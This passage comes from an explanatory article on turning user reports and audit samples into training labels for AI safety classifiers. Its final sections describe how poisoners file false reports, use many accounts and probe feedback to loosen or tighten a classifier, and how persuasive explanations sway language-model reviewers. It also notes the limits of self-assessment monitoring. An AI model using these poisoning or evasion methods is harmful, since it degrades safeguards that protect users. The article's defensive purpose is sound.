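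Feedback about an answer is also easier to check than a user's claims about themselves. A reviewer can check "You reversed the condition" by reading the answer, but "I'm revising for a pharmacology exam" is a claim about a stranger, and a poisoner could write it too. The student would help more by pointing out that the maximum dose is printed on every packet, because the reviewer can verify that without trusting her.

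### Selective labels

However good the explanations are, reports cover only some of the decisions. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision itself determines whether anyone learns the right answer. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, gives the example of a bank, which finds out whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. Similarly, a court finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if it releases him, and an employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the areas where the problem occurs.

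A chatbot company that relies on user reports hears about some of the harmless requests it blocked but almost nothing about the harmful ones it allowed. A bank has the opposite problem, because it learns which of its loans went bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid.

An evaluation that uses only the labelled cases can therefore give very inaccurate results. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) makes this point about predicting whether patients will recover, where treatment decisions determine which outcomes doctors see. As an extreme case, suppose the developer of the invented service uses the day's 148 reports about blocks, all correctly labelled, as a test set. Only blocked requests produce these reports, so the classifier flagged all 48 harmful requests and all 100 acceptable ones in the set.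 Its measured recall and false-positive rate are therefore both 100%, while the true values are 95% and 0.5%.

The usual statistical correction for this gives more weight to the kinds of cases that are under-represented among the labels. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states two assumptions under which its estimates are valid. The first, conditional missingness at random, is that among cases with the same recorded features, the chance of having a label does not depend on what the label would be. The second, strict overlap, is that every kind of case has a real chance of getting a label.

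Reweighting user reports probably won't correct for the mistakes they miss, for two reasons. First, whether people complain about a blocked request depends partly on whether they meant harm, and the logs can look identical either way. Second, a successful request for phishing help has almost no chance of being reported, and reweighting can't make up for missing examples. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail under selective labels even when the records contain everything that influenced the decision. They suggest filling in some of the missing labels in cases where experts consistently agree. Without some remedy, the gap can also persist from one version of the classifier to the next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes a simple model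 in which the decision-maker, after deployment, only ever observes one kind of case with one outcome.

If a chatbot company still has the text of a request that its classifier allowed, and is permitted to read it, a reviewer can supply the missing label by reading the answer and deciding whether it broke the written policy. A court can't do the same for a jailed defendant, because nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released. But the company doesn't have the staff to read a million requests a day, so it has to choose a sample.

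### Audit samples

An audit sample is a set of classifier decisions that the developer selects at random, with known probabilities, and has people review, whether or not anyone reported them. It can satisfy both assumptions that user reports violate, because the requests to be labeled are chosen at random and the developer can give every request some chance of being chosen.

A service can learn how often its blocks are wrong without any user complaints, and with little work, by auditing a random sample of blocked requests. If the invented service reviewed 200 of its 5,945 daily blocks, it would expect to find 168 mistakes, and its estimate would usually fall within five percentage points of the true rate of 84%.

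Missed harms are far harder to find. The classifier allows 994,055 requests a day, of which 50 are harmful. If reviewers read a random 10,000 of the allowed requests each day, they will find an average of 0.5 misses a day, and none on about 60% of days. At one minute per request, 10,000 reviews take about 167 hours, or a day's work for 21 people. Reviewers would also have to be very accurate, since wrongly marking one request in 1,000 as harmful would produce ten false finds a day.

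A better plan is to sample more heavily where misses are likely. Suppose that the 1% of allowed requests with the highest classifier scores, those just below the threshold, contain 80% of the misses. That group has about 9,940 requests and 40 misses. If reviewers read 5,000 of those requests, they will find about 20 misses. They can use the other 5,000 reviews on the remaining 984,000 requests, which contain 10 misses, but will usually find none.

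The developer can't simply scale up the result. Twenty misses in 10,000 reviews would suggest about 2,000 a day across all allowed traffic, 40 times the true number, because the sample deliberately over-represents risky requests. The remedy is to weight each reviewed request by the inverse of its probability of selection:

estimated number of misses = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ

The sum covers every reviewed request i. The value yᵢ is 1 if the reviewer finds that the classifier missed a harm and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the probability that the developer would select that request for review. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. A request with a 1 in 200 chance of selection stands for 200 similar requests, most of which nobody read.

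In the example, each high-scoring request had a probability of about 0.5 of being reviewed, so each miss found in that group counts as two, and the 20 misses give an estimate of 40. The other requests each had a probability of about 0.005, so a miss found there counts as 197. On 19 days out of 20, reviewers will find no misses among these other requests, and the estimate will stay near 40, which is too low. On the remaining day they will find one, and the estimate will jump to about 237. Over many days, the estimates average 50, which is the true figure.

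The targeted sample finds 40 times as many misses as the uniform one, but its estimate of the total is only moderately better. The standard deviation of a single day's estimate is about 45, compared with 70 for uniform sampling. If the developer pools 30 days, these fall to about 8 and 13. The developer therefore has to divide reviewers' time between collecting training examples and counting misses accurately. Reviewers find more examples among the high-scoring requests, but reading more of the low-scoring ones improves the count, because a single miss found there changes the estimate so much.

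The audit has two remaining weaknesses. First, it relies on the classifier's scores to decide which requests to review most. Liu and colleagues found that guard models are often very confident when they are wrong, so a harmful request may score 0.02, and reviewers check few requests with scores that low. The audit still allows for such misses, because low-scoring requests have some chance of selection, but it will find very few of them. Second, if a customer has a zero-retention agreement, the company may have no text to review, so those requests have no chance of selection. The estimate then covers only the customers whose traffic the company can read, and they may misuse the service more or less often than the rest.

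### Self-assessment as a second source of missed cases

A developer needs a signal from outside the classifier under test to find the low-scoring misses. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a combination of proactive detection and user reports for the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the Act. The company published details of a new detection method in October 2026.

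*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes how Claude assesses its own conversations. After each of Claude's replies, the system adds a short instruction such as "Please reflect on the safety of this conversation". Claude then states whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a person should look at it, and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. This takes little compute because the intermediate results from processing the conversation are still in memory (the KV cache), and Claude only has to read the instruction and write a few words.

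The system has been running since June. Business Today reports that it covers a large part of Claude's traffic and every Claude model released since Fable 5. Users do not see the assessments. A bad assessment marks the conversation for later investigation, while the real-time classifiers continue to do the blocking.

Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment on Fable 5 flags 78% of potentially harmful conversations and 94% of high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Anthropic measured the first two figures against the conversations flagged by a stronger "prompted classifier", a language model that works from written instructions, and not against all harmful conversations, which nobody has counted. So 78% is the share of that classifier's flags that self-assessment also raises, and 94% is the same share among its high-priority flags. A harmful conversation that both systems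 overlook lowers neither figure. The stronger classifier can also be wrong, and a correct judgment by self-assessment then counts as an error.

A 1% false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking. At the invented service, it would mean flagging about 9,940 of the acceptable requests that the classifier allowed. If self-assessment also caught 78% of the 50 misses, it would flag 39 harmful requests, so about one flag in 250 would be correct. The flags would still be very useful for an audit, because 1% of the traffic would contain nearly 80% of the misses, almost the same concentration as in the high-scoring group above. The developer could sample the flagged requests heavily and the rest lightly, using the same weights. The real yield would probably be lower, because the 78% covers harmful conversations in general, and those that one classifier has already missed are likely to be harder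 to spot.

O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a separate moderation model, for all its limits, is isolated from whatever prompt persuaded the main model to help, while self-assessment relies on the persuaded model to notice what happened. He expects companies to use both kinds of check. Business Today reports that Anthropic accepts that self-assessment can miss harmful activity, especially when users deliberately try to get around the safeguards.

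The experiments on chat answers offer some indirect evidence for this worry. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that when Qwen3-8B judged pairs of its own revisions, it preferred the one that had fixed the error in 68% of cases, while a stronger model did so in 81%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figure was about 55% for both it and the stronger judge. A second model helped only when it was considerably more capable than the first, and no attacker was trying to deceive any of these models.

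Zhang and colleagues say that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible, because a model that has processed a long conversation can detect patterns that a small classifier reading one message cannot. To find harms that both systems miss, the developer still has to include in its audit sample some conversations that neither flagged, even though reviewers will read thousands of harmless ones for each miss they find.

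## Turning reports into training labels

The invented service receives 148 reports a day about blocked requests, and 48 of them are invalid. If a developer relabelled every reported request as acceptable, about a third of the new labels would be wrong. Reviewers therefore have to decide which reports are valid before any of them become training labels.

### Four ways a report can mislead

Some users may mistakenly blame the classifier for the chat model's refusal, or report the wrong message after a fallback. A reviewer can usually settle these cases quickly from the service's logs. If the classifier never flagged the request, the report should go to the team that trains the chat model.

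Other users understand the decision but disagree with the policy. A novelist might ask for a working nerve agent recipe to make a scene convincing, and sincerely argue that fiction deserves an exception. If the policy makes no such exception, the classifier was right and the label stays "harmful". His report should go to the people who write the policy. If the developer records it as a false positive instead, the training data will contain nearly identical requests with opposite labels, and the classifier will become less reliable on all of them. The policy will also have changed in practice without anyone deciding to change it. If the policy team accepts his argument, the developer can rewrite the rule and relabel every stored example it affects, including those nobody reported.

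Sometimes the policy doesn't make clear which label is correct. Suppose a user asks which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. A rule against "instructions for producing toxic gases" may or may not cover this, since the same list is also a safety warning. Two careful reviewers could disagree, so the label would depend on who opened the report. It's better to hold the report until the policy team has clarified the rule, and then add the request to the policy as an example.

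The reviewer may also lack context. "How much would be fatal?" means one thing after a message about a dog that ate chocolate and another after a message about a hated relative. If the reviewer can't recover the earlier messages, she shouldn't assign a label. At other times, the reviewer knows more than the classifier did. A toxicologist may prove her profession in her report, but if the classifier reads only the text, an "acceptable" label would train it to allow the same text from anyone. The label should be based only on what the classifier could read, and giving the toxicologist verified access is a better remedy.

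Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found similar causes behind disagreements between annotators. Using a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 chatbot conversations, they fitted a small set of readable rules to each person's ratings and compared them with rules fitted to experts' ratings. Some annotators had marked a conversation unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to rate the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions can fix that mistake. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing, or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The experts considered these replies safe, but the policy didn't make that clear.

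Oesterling and colleagues add a third cause, real differences in values, and warn that it is hard to separate from ambiguity, because clarifying a rule often means choosing whose values it follows. User reports will be hard to sort for the same reason. The novelist, for example, might say he disputes only the reviewer's reading of the policy, not the policy itself.

### The adjudication procedure

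A popular question that the classifier wrongly blocks may bring in hundreds of reports. Grouping duplicates lets reviewers label the question once. They should keep the number of reports, which shows how many people the mistake affects, but the training data needs only a few copies of the question, since more would make it outweigh many rarer ones. Software that groups similar texts can also put a harmful variant among harmless ones, so reviewers should spot-check the groups and separate requests that came with different context.

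Reviewers should order the queue by severity first, so that a report that the service gave out instructions for a biological weapon is read before complaints about recipes. Within each severity level, they can start with the decisions the classifier was least sure about, since those are more likely to be wrong. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested general-purpose models and dedicated guards on seven safety benchmarks and found that setting aside the least confident decisions lowered the error rate among the rest for every model, though by very different amounts. But this order puts confident mistakes last within each severity level, and those may show the most about what the classifier has learned wrongly, so reviewers should also take some reports at random.

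The reviewer should judge the request without seeing the classifier's verdict, because it could influence her own. If the queue contains only reported blocks, she will know the verdict even when the screen hides it. The developer can prevent this by mixing in requests from the audit sample, including ones the classifier allowed, and cases that senior reviewers have already settled. The developer can also use the settled cases to measure how often each reviewer is wrong. The reviewer can read the user's explanation after making a first judgment and note whether it changed her mind. Language models acting as reviewers need the same protection, because a persuasive argument can sway them too.

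A second reviewer greatly reduces the number of wrong labels. Suppose each reviewer accepts 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones, and their mistakes are independent. The table shows the results for the service's 100 valid and 48 invalid reports.

| Outcome | Valid reports | Invalid reports | Share of wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer accepts | 90 | 4.8 | 5.1% |
| A single reviewer rejects | 10 | 43.2 | 18.8% |
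| Two reviewers both accept | 81 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| Two reviewers both reject | 1 | 38.9 | 2.5% |
| Two reviewers disagree | 18 | 8.6 | No label yet |

With one reviewer, about 5% of accepted reports are invalid. Requiring two reviewers to accept each report cuts this to about 0.6%, but loses 19 of the 100 valid reports. The second reviewer matters more when invalid reports are common. With 190 invalid reports instead of 48, the invalid share of accepted reports would be 17% with one reviewer and 2.3% with two.

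Rejected reports need as much care as accepted ones. If a developer labeled every complaint rejected after a single review as a confirmed harmful request, nearly a fifth of those labels would be wrong, and training on them would teach the classifier to repeat mistakes that users had correctly reported.

When the two reviewers disagree, the outcome should be "undecided". A third reviewer could read these 27 or so reports, and that vote would recover about 16 of the 18 valid ones. The service would then keep 97 of the 100 valid reports, with 1.4% noise. But reviewers should also be able to leave a case undecided when the policy is unclear, because a majority vote would hide the ambiguity. These cases should be kept, but left out of training until the policy team has clarified the rule. Discarding them would remove borderline requests from the training set, and those are the requests the classifier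 has the most trouble with.

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a similar procedure for relabelling data from nine safety datasets. Three models from different companies labelled each conversation, and the researchers accepted a label only if all three agreed on both the verdict and the kind of harm. The models agreed on 20,133 conversations. The researchers sent the disputed ones to annotators, along with strict definitions and standard examples.

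### Why reviewers make the same mistakes

The 0.6% noise figure in the table depends on the reviewers making independent mistakes, which they rarely do. They've usually had the same training, and they read the same ambiguous rule and the same misleading explanation from the user. The second reviewer is therefore more likely than usual to accept an invalid report that the first one accepted. If the second accepted half of those reports instead of 10%, the noise would be about 2.9%.

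Language models can share mistakes too. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items from six safety datasets under the datasets' own policies, without seeing the existing labels. Cohen's kappa was 0.92 between the two models, and 0.89 and 0.87 between each model and the existing labels. Because the items were balanced between harmful and harmless, each model must have disagreed with roughly 8 to 10 of those labels. The models may have found real errors in the datasets or made the same mistakes. We can't tell which from their agreement alone, so a person has to read the disputed items.

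Oesterling and colleagues found more disagreement when they had five older models label responses from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of the responses. They estimate that 3,000 to 6,000 BeaverTails labels could change if different people relabelled the data, though this assumes that people disagree at least as much as the models did. Hu's models may have agreed more often because they were newer, or because they had a policy to apply. BeaverTails provides only "safe" and "unsafe" labels, without detailed guidelines.

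*VModA* (2025) reports a much more alarming result, in which annotators rejected the original label on 525 of 683 items from a dataset of harmful COVID-19 memes and 356 of 489 from a dataset of hateful memes. Careless labelling can't easily explain rejection rates above 70%, because even labels assigned by coin toss would be wrong only about half the time. The annotators may have applied a different definition of harm, or the items may have been unusually doubtful. A developer who checks old labels against a revised policy could get a similar result, and should separate labels that were always wrong from those that the new policy made wrong.

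### Correcting the training for known noise

Even careful adjudication leaves some wrong labels, but a developer who knows how often they occur can adjust the training. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, which they call class-conditional noise. For a safety classifier there are two such rates:

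- ρ(harmful) is the chance that a truly harmful request gets the label "acceptable".
- ρ(acceptable) is the chance that a truly acceptable request gets the label "harmful".

In ordinary training, the loss is a number that measures how badly the classifier's score fits a label, and training tries to make the average loss small. Write y for the label an item received and y′ for the opposite label. Natarajan and colleagues replace the ordinary loss with:

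corrected loss(y) = [(1 − ρ(y′)) × loss(y) − ρ(y) × loss(y′)] / [1 − ρ(harmful) − ρ(acceptable)]

The formula gives the received label slightly more weight than usual and subtracts a little of the loss for the opposite label. With both noise rates at 10%, as for the single reviewer above, an item labelled acceptable gets:

corrected loss = 1.125 × loss(acceptable) − 0.125 × loss(harmful)

For example, the classifier scored the pharmacy student's question at 0.93. With the usual logarithmic loss, the loss is 2.66 if the label is "acceptable" and 0.07 if it is "harmful". The correction changes these values to 2.98 and −0.25. Her question is acceptable, and a reviewer labels it correctly nine times in ten, so the average corrected loss is 0.9 × 2.98 − 0.1 × 0.25, or 2.66, the same as the loss with the true label. The errors cancel out across many examples, though the correction doesn't repair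 any individual label.

This method doesn't work on raw user reports. Every report about a block claims that the request was acceptable, so all the harmful requests reported get the wrong label and none of the acceptable ones do. The two noise rates are therefore 100% and 0%, and the formula divides by zero. The method requires the rates to add up to less than 100%, which means the labels must carry some information about whether a request is harmful, and adjudication provides that information.

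The correction also becomes less stable as noise increases. When both rates are 10%, the developer divides by 0.8, which magnifies random variation only slightly. When both are 40%, the developer divides by 0.2 and needs far more examples to get a reliable result.

Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler method, which only changes how much each kind of label counts. The weight on items labelled acceptable is:

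α = (1 − ρ(harmful) + ρ(acceptable)) / 2

Items labelled harmful get the remaining weight, 1 − α. If lenient reviewers accept 30% of invalid reports and reject 10% of valid ones, α is 0.4, so a "harmful" label counts 1.5 times as much as an "acceptable" one. This makes sense because lenient reviewers seldom call a request harmful without good reason. On an artificial dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted, the two methods reached over 88% accuracy.

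To meet the conditions, a developer has to estimate the noise rates, a requirement that *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the bottleneck in practice. Natarajan and colleagues tuned the rates by testing different values on held-out data. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) combined corrected losses for neural networks with methods that estimate the rates from the noisy labels. A service that mixes settled cases into the review queue can measure the rates more directly. If a reviewer mislabels 20 of 200 harmful cases, her error rate on them is about 10%, give or take four percentage points.

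The assumption that noise depends only on the class is harder to defend for user reports. Suppose that 40 of the 48 invalid reports concern everyday subjects, where the reviewer wrongly accepts 5%, and the other 8 concern laboratory biology, where she wrongly accepts 35%. She wrongly accepts 4.8 in total, the 10% assumed above. But a correction based on 10% allows for only 0.8 wrong acceptances in biology, when there are actually 2.8. If she also accepts 9 valid biology reports, almost a quarter of the new "acceptable" labels in biology will be wrong. Training on them could make the classifier more lenient in biology, where mistakes are most dangerous.

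*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers label noise that varies from item to item, with class-conditional noise as a special case. A practical compromise is to measure reviewers' error rates separately for each subject, though this needs more settled cases. Experiments in a very different field suggest that this is worth the effort. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) added wrong labels to heart ultrasound images used to train a model that outlines parts of the heart. The model was fairly robust to random errors, but systematic errors did more damage.

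### Estimating reliability without an answer key

Settled cases take a lot of work, because senior reviewers have to agree on each one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates without knowing the right answers. They worked with patient records, where nobody knows the "true" response. At a chatbot company, the observers would be the reviewers and the unknown answer would be whether a report is valid.

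The method starts with a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority verdict on each report, and uses it to estimate each reviewer's error rates. It then repeats two steps, which documentation from Toloka, a data-labelling company, sets out:

1. Use the current error rates, and the share of reports thought to be valid, to calculate the probability that each report is valid.
2. Use those probabilities to recalculate every reviewer's error rates.

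The repetition stops once the numbers settle. For the first step, suppose that reviewer A accepts 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones, while the less careful reviewer B accepts 70% and 30%. About 68% of all reports are valid. If A accepts a report and B rejects it, then:

P(valid) = (0.68 × 0.9 × 0.3) / (0.68 × 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.32 × 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.89

If B accepts a report and A rejects it, the probability that the report is correct is only about 0.35. A simple vote would be tied in both cases. The second step counts A's acceptance of the first report as 0.89 of a correct acceptance and 0.11 of a wrong one.

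This method needs several observers for most items, but most blocked requests have only one reporter. The basic version with two verdicts has one unknown for the share of valid reports and two for each reviewer's error rates. Three reviewers who read the same reports produce seven independent frequencies from their combinations of verdicts, which matches the seven unknowns. Two reviewers produce only three frequencies for five unknowns, and one reviewer produces one frequency for three. Grouping duplicate reports is of limited help because even if fifty people report the same block, they all claim that it was wrong, and people who thought it was right don't file reports.

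The method suits company reviewers better, because they can both accept and reject reports, and the developer can assign three of them to some of the same reports. The version of the model in the documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, is fairly easy to extend to cases where each reviewer reads only some of the reports. But the basic method assumes that reviewers make independent mistakes and that every valid report is equally easy to recognise. If two of the three reviewers misread the policy in the same way, they will seem reliable because they agree, and the one who reads it correctly will get a poor score. The developer can detect this by checking the reviewers' answers on a few reports whose correct label is already settled.

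Confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang introduced, identifies labels that are probably wrong. It divides the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others, so that no model scores an item it was trained on. For each label category, it averages the models' confidence in that category over all the items labelled with it. If requests labelled harmful have an average harm score of 0.8, any request labelled acceptable that scores 0.8 or more counts as a suspected error. The developer can estimate the noise rates from the number of suspected errors in each direction, and can remove the suspected items before training again.

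This method also assumes class-conditional noise, and it has a further weakness with user reports, which exist because a classifier may have been wrong. The pharmacy student's question scored 0.93, so if the new model shares the old one's mistake, confident learning will treat her correct label as an error. Deleting that label would remove an example that could have corrected the mistake. The method is safer for choosing which labels a person should recheck than for deleting labels automatically.

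### Trusting some reporters more than others

A developer could also use a reporter's past reports to judge how much weight to give the next one. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, tested this idea for the bank JPMorgan, where employees might correct a classifier that sorts documents. Each user gets a trust score:

trust = number of times the classifier agreed with the user's label / number of labels the user gave

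The classifier then trains only on labels from users with high enough scores.

The experiments used about 2,300 emails in four categories and 6,100 Reuters news articles in ten. Lockhart and colleagues divided each dataset into ten chunks, trained a simple classifier on the first with correct labels, and updated it after each later chunk. One of five simulated users labelled each document. Reliable users always gave the correct category, and noisy users picked one at random. A confused user made the same mistakes every time, such as labelling every medical email as computer graphics. The researchers ran each trial 100 times and compared the method with trusting every user and with knowing exactly which users to trust.

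In the trials with noisy users, the method accepted feedback from everyone for the first three rounds and then required a trust score above 0.3. Filtering was mostly unnecessary when only one user was noisy, because the classifier that trusted everyone did almost as well as it could have. With four noisy users out of five, filtering clearly helped on the Reuters articles in the later rounds but made very little difference on the emails.

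One confused user among four reliable ones did much more damage than one noisy user. For these trials, Lockhart and colleagues dropped the warm-up and accepted only users with above-average trust scores. Filtering helped immediately on both datasets. On the Reuters articles it did as well as knowing exactly whom to trust, but on the emails it did less well than that and occasionally worse than trusting everyone. The researchers suspect that the classifier's early mistakes made it disagree with reliable users, which lowered their trust scores, so it stopped learning from them and kept disagreeing with them.

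That problem would be far worse for a safety classifier. The simulated users labelled every document they received, but a chatbot user normally reports only decisions she thinks are wrong. The classifier therefore disagrees with every label she gives, and her trust score is always zero, however often she is right. The 0.3 threshold is also unsuitable for a safety classifier. With four or ten categories, someone guessing at random agrees with the classifier 25% or 10% of the time, but with only "harmful" and "acceptable" it's 50%.

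One possible fix is to count silence as agreement. In *Civil Society in the Loop*, Pustet, Steffen and colleagues (2025) consider this for a tool that monitors extremist channels on Telegram. They expect users to give feedback mostly when they disagree with a label, and suggest treating posts that a user saw but left unmarked as weak approval. This requires tracking what each user has seen, which raises privacy problems. Counting silence as agreement would also penalise the users whom a safety classifier misjudges most often. If the service wrongly blocks 40 of a virologist's 50 questions and she reports all 40, her trust score is 0.2, below the threshold.

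A better trust score would use the results of adjudication, because these measure whether the user was right:

trust = (7 + valid reports) / (10 + all adjudicated reports)

The 7 and 10 give every new user an imaginary record of seven valid reports out of ten, close to the service's average of 68%. This keeps a single report from changing the score much. The pharmacy student starts at 0.70 and rises to 0.73 after one valid report. If reviewers have upheld 18 of the virologist's first 20 reports, her score is 25/30, or 0.83. A user with one valid report out of 20 has a score of 0.27.

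The developer can use these scores to decide where a second reviewer is most useful. Using the same error rates as before, a report from the virologist has about a 2% chance of being invalid after one reviewer accepts it. For the user with a score of 0.27, the chance is 23%, so his accepted reports should go to a second reviewer. The developer shouldn't just discard his reports, since roughly a quarter of them may be valid.

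Adjudicated trust has limits too. Most users will report only once or twice, so their scores will stay near the starting value. A reviewer who misunderstands virology will lower the virologist's score with every wrong rejection. Someone can also earn trust with easy, valid reports and later use it to get a false one accepted. Trust should therefore influence how much checking a report gets, but the label should still come from the written policy.

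### Requests that staff may not read

All of this assumes that a reviewer can read the request, which zero-retention agreements and other privacy rules may prevent. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested whether a second model could estimate if a guard's decision was correct without a person reading the text. The second model receives the request and the guard's verdict, but not the guard's internal scores. It is trained on other data that people could read and label.

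Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft used 13 safety and security datasets and three guards. They held out each dataset in turn to imitate unfamiliar traffic. The most successful version gave GPT-5.4 written instructions and ten labelled examples. The table compares its best results with those from assuming that every guard decision is correct.

| Guard | Accuracy when assuming the guard is always right | Best accuracy with GPT-5.4 |
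|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 was still often wrong about individual decisions. Depending on the guard and the instructions, it found 57% to 73% of the guard's errors, and 54% to 75% of the decisions it flagged as wrong were actually wrong. Training on its judgments as if they were adjudicated labels would therefore add a lot of noise.

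Smaller models that Faulkner and colleagues trained for the task gave a probability for each decision. These probabilities differed from actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average, but they were useful for ranking decisions. With the best ranking for each guard, a service could automatically accept the top 24% to 36% of decisions while keeping the error rate among them to 10%. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking decisions and choosing which to check, but warn against using it to estimate a guard's overall accuracy.

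Some agreements forbid even another model from reading the text. For these cases, the researchers removed personal details and converted each request into a noisy string of ones and zeros that preserves some of its meaning. The results were much weaker. At the same 10% error limit, the service could automatically accept 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's decisions and under 2% of those from the other two guards.

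A bank with a zero-retention agreement could use the stronger version to rank its employees' reports and have its own reviewer read those most likely to be valid. The bank could then send the AI company a rewritten example without client details. The method would probably be less helpful for finding missed harms, because such harms are so rare among the requests a classifier allows.

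## False reports meant to steer the classifier

Most of the people who file the invented service's 48 invalid reports a day have misread the policy or want an answer. Poisoners file reports they know to be false in order to change what the next classifier learns.

### Loosening and tightening

Some people who file false reports want the classifier to allow harmful content, so they report correct blocks as mistakes. Spammers and fraudsters have a reason to do this, as do people who sell ways around a chatbot's safeguards. Others want the classifier to block acceptable content, so they report harmless material as harmful content that the classifier missed. A company might do this to a competitor, or a government to its critics.

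Spammers have tried to loosen Gmail's filter on a large scale. Users can tell Gmail that an email in the spam folder is not spam, and Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly did this for huge numbers of spam emails. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. His account of Google's own defences is good evidence that organised groups try this. It is weak evidence about how well it works, because he doesn't say how many reports each attempt involved or whether any of them changed the filter.

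In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a simple spam filter, useless. A user would have been right to label the attacker's emails as spam, but training on them made the filter reject legitimate mail too. Checking the labels would not have stopped this attack, because the damage came from which emails the attacker chose to send.

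In December 2021, *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) described a network in Vietnam that falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government so that Facebook would remove them. The network sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints, mostly from genuine and duplicate accounts. Facebook had removed E47, a separate group that organised its members to report posts they disliked, in July of that year, according to Pearson's *Facebook says it removes accounts which targeted Vietnamese activists*. Meta's *Security* page now includes mass reporting in its count of more than 200 takedowns of coordinated abuse since 2017.

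The Vietnamese government called the affected users "anti-state", according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. Some of those who filed the complaints may have sincerely believed the posts were harmful, so reviewers can't decide whether a report is correct by guessing the reporter's motives.

The Vietnamese network wanted to silence particular people, and it could see their posts. A chatbot's users can't see one another's conversations, so a poisoner who wants the classifier to be stricter has to report his own harmless conversations as missed harms. If the developer trains on these reports, the classifier becomes stricter for everyone on the subject of those conversations. The invented service receives about one report of a missed harm a day, so 20 false ones in a day would make up about 95% of that day's total.

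### What a campaign does to the review queue

Suppose a poisoner files 500 false reports a day, all about requests that the classifier was right to block, on top of the service's usual 148 reports. Each reviewer still accepts 90% of valid reports and 10% of invalid ones, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent. The table shows what enters the training data.

| Reports at the invented service | Review | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports accepted | Share of wrong labels |
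|---|---|---|---|---|
| The usual 148 | One reviewer | 90 | 4.8 | 5% |
| The usual 148 | Two must accept | 81 | 0.5 | 0.6% |
| 500 false reports added | One reviewer | 90 | 54.8 | 38% |
| 500 false reports added | Two must accept | 81 | 5.5 | 6% |
| 500 added, grouped so that reviewers read 10 | Two must accept | 81 | 0.6 | 0.7% |

With one reviewer, well over a third of the accepted labels are wrong. A second reviewer reduces this to about 6%, and grouping near-identical reports almost cancels the effect of the campaign. Grouping works because the poisoner relied only on volume. If he varied the requests enough for the software to treat them as 500 separate cases, the share of wrong labels would return to about 6%.

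A campaign can also do damage even if reviewers accept none of its false labels. If the reviewers have time for only 148 reports a day and pick them at random from the 648, they will read about 23 valid reports instead of 100. The classifier will then keep making most of the mistakes that honest users reported.

Using many accounts makes the reports look independent and gets around per-person limits. It also weakens trust scores, because every new account at the invented service starts at 0.70. A poisoner with 500 new accounts looks like 500 ordinary users until reviewers have checked some of their reports.

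If the service tells users whether reviewers accepted their reports, a poisoner can learn which kinds of request reviewers will let through and concentrate on those. Bursztein advises companies to keep feedback to a minimum, delay it as long as possible and leave out confidence values and detailed error codes. But this also keeps honest users from finding out whether they were right. A reasonable compromise is to send a short outcome some weeks later, without the reviewer's reasoning. This will slow a poisoner down but won't stop him, because he can always send the same request to the next version of the classifier and see whether it still blocks it. The notices that users now get when a safeguard acts make that easy.

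### Explanations that change a reviewer's mind

Reviewers at the hypothetical service reject 90% of invalid reports, but persuasive explanations could lower that rate. The drop could be large if a language model reviews the reports.

In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a false objection changes a language model's verdict. They asked each model whether a text was hateful or normal, then showed it a made-up judgment from "a trained human annotator" supporting the wrong answer, and asked again. The texts came from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains social media posts involving stereotypes, and the Implicit Hate Corpus, which contains both open and veiled hate.

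The annotator's objection took four forms. In the simplest, he gave only the opposite label. In the second, he added a reason specific to the text. GPT-5.1 wrote these reasons, and people checked that they were plausible. In the third, he cited a general rule that moved the line between hateful and normal in the direction he wanted. In the fourth, he gave both the reason and the rule.

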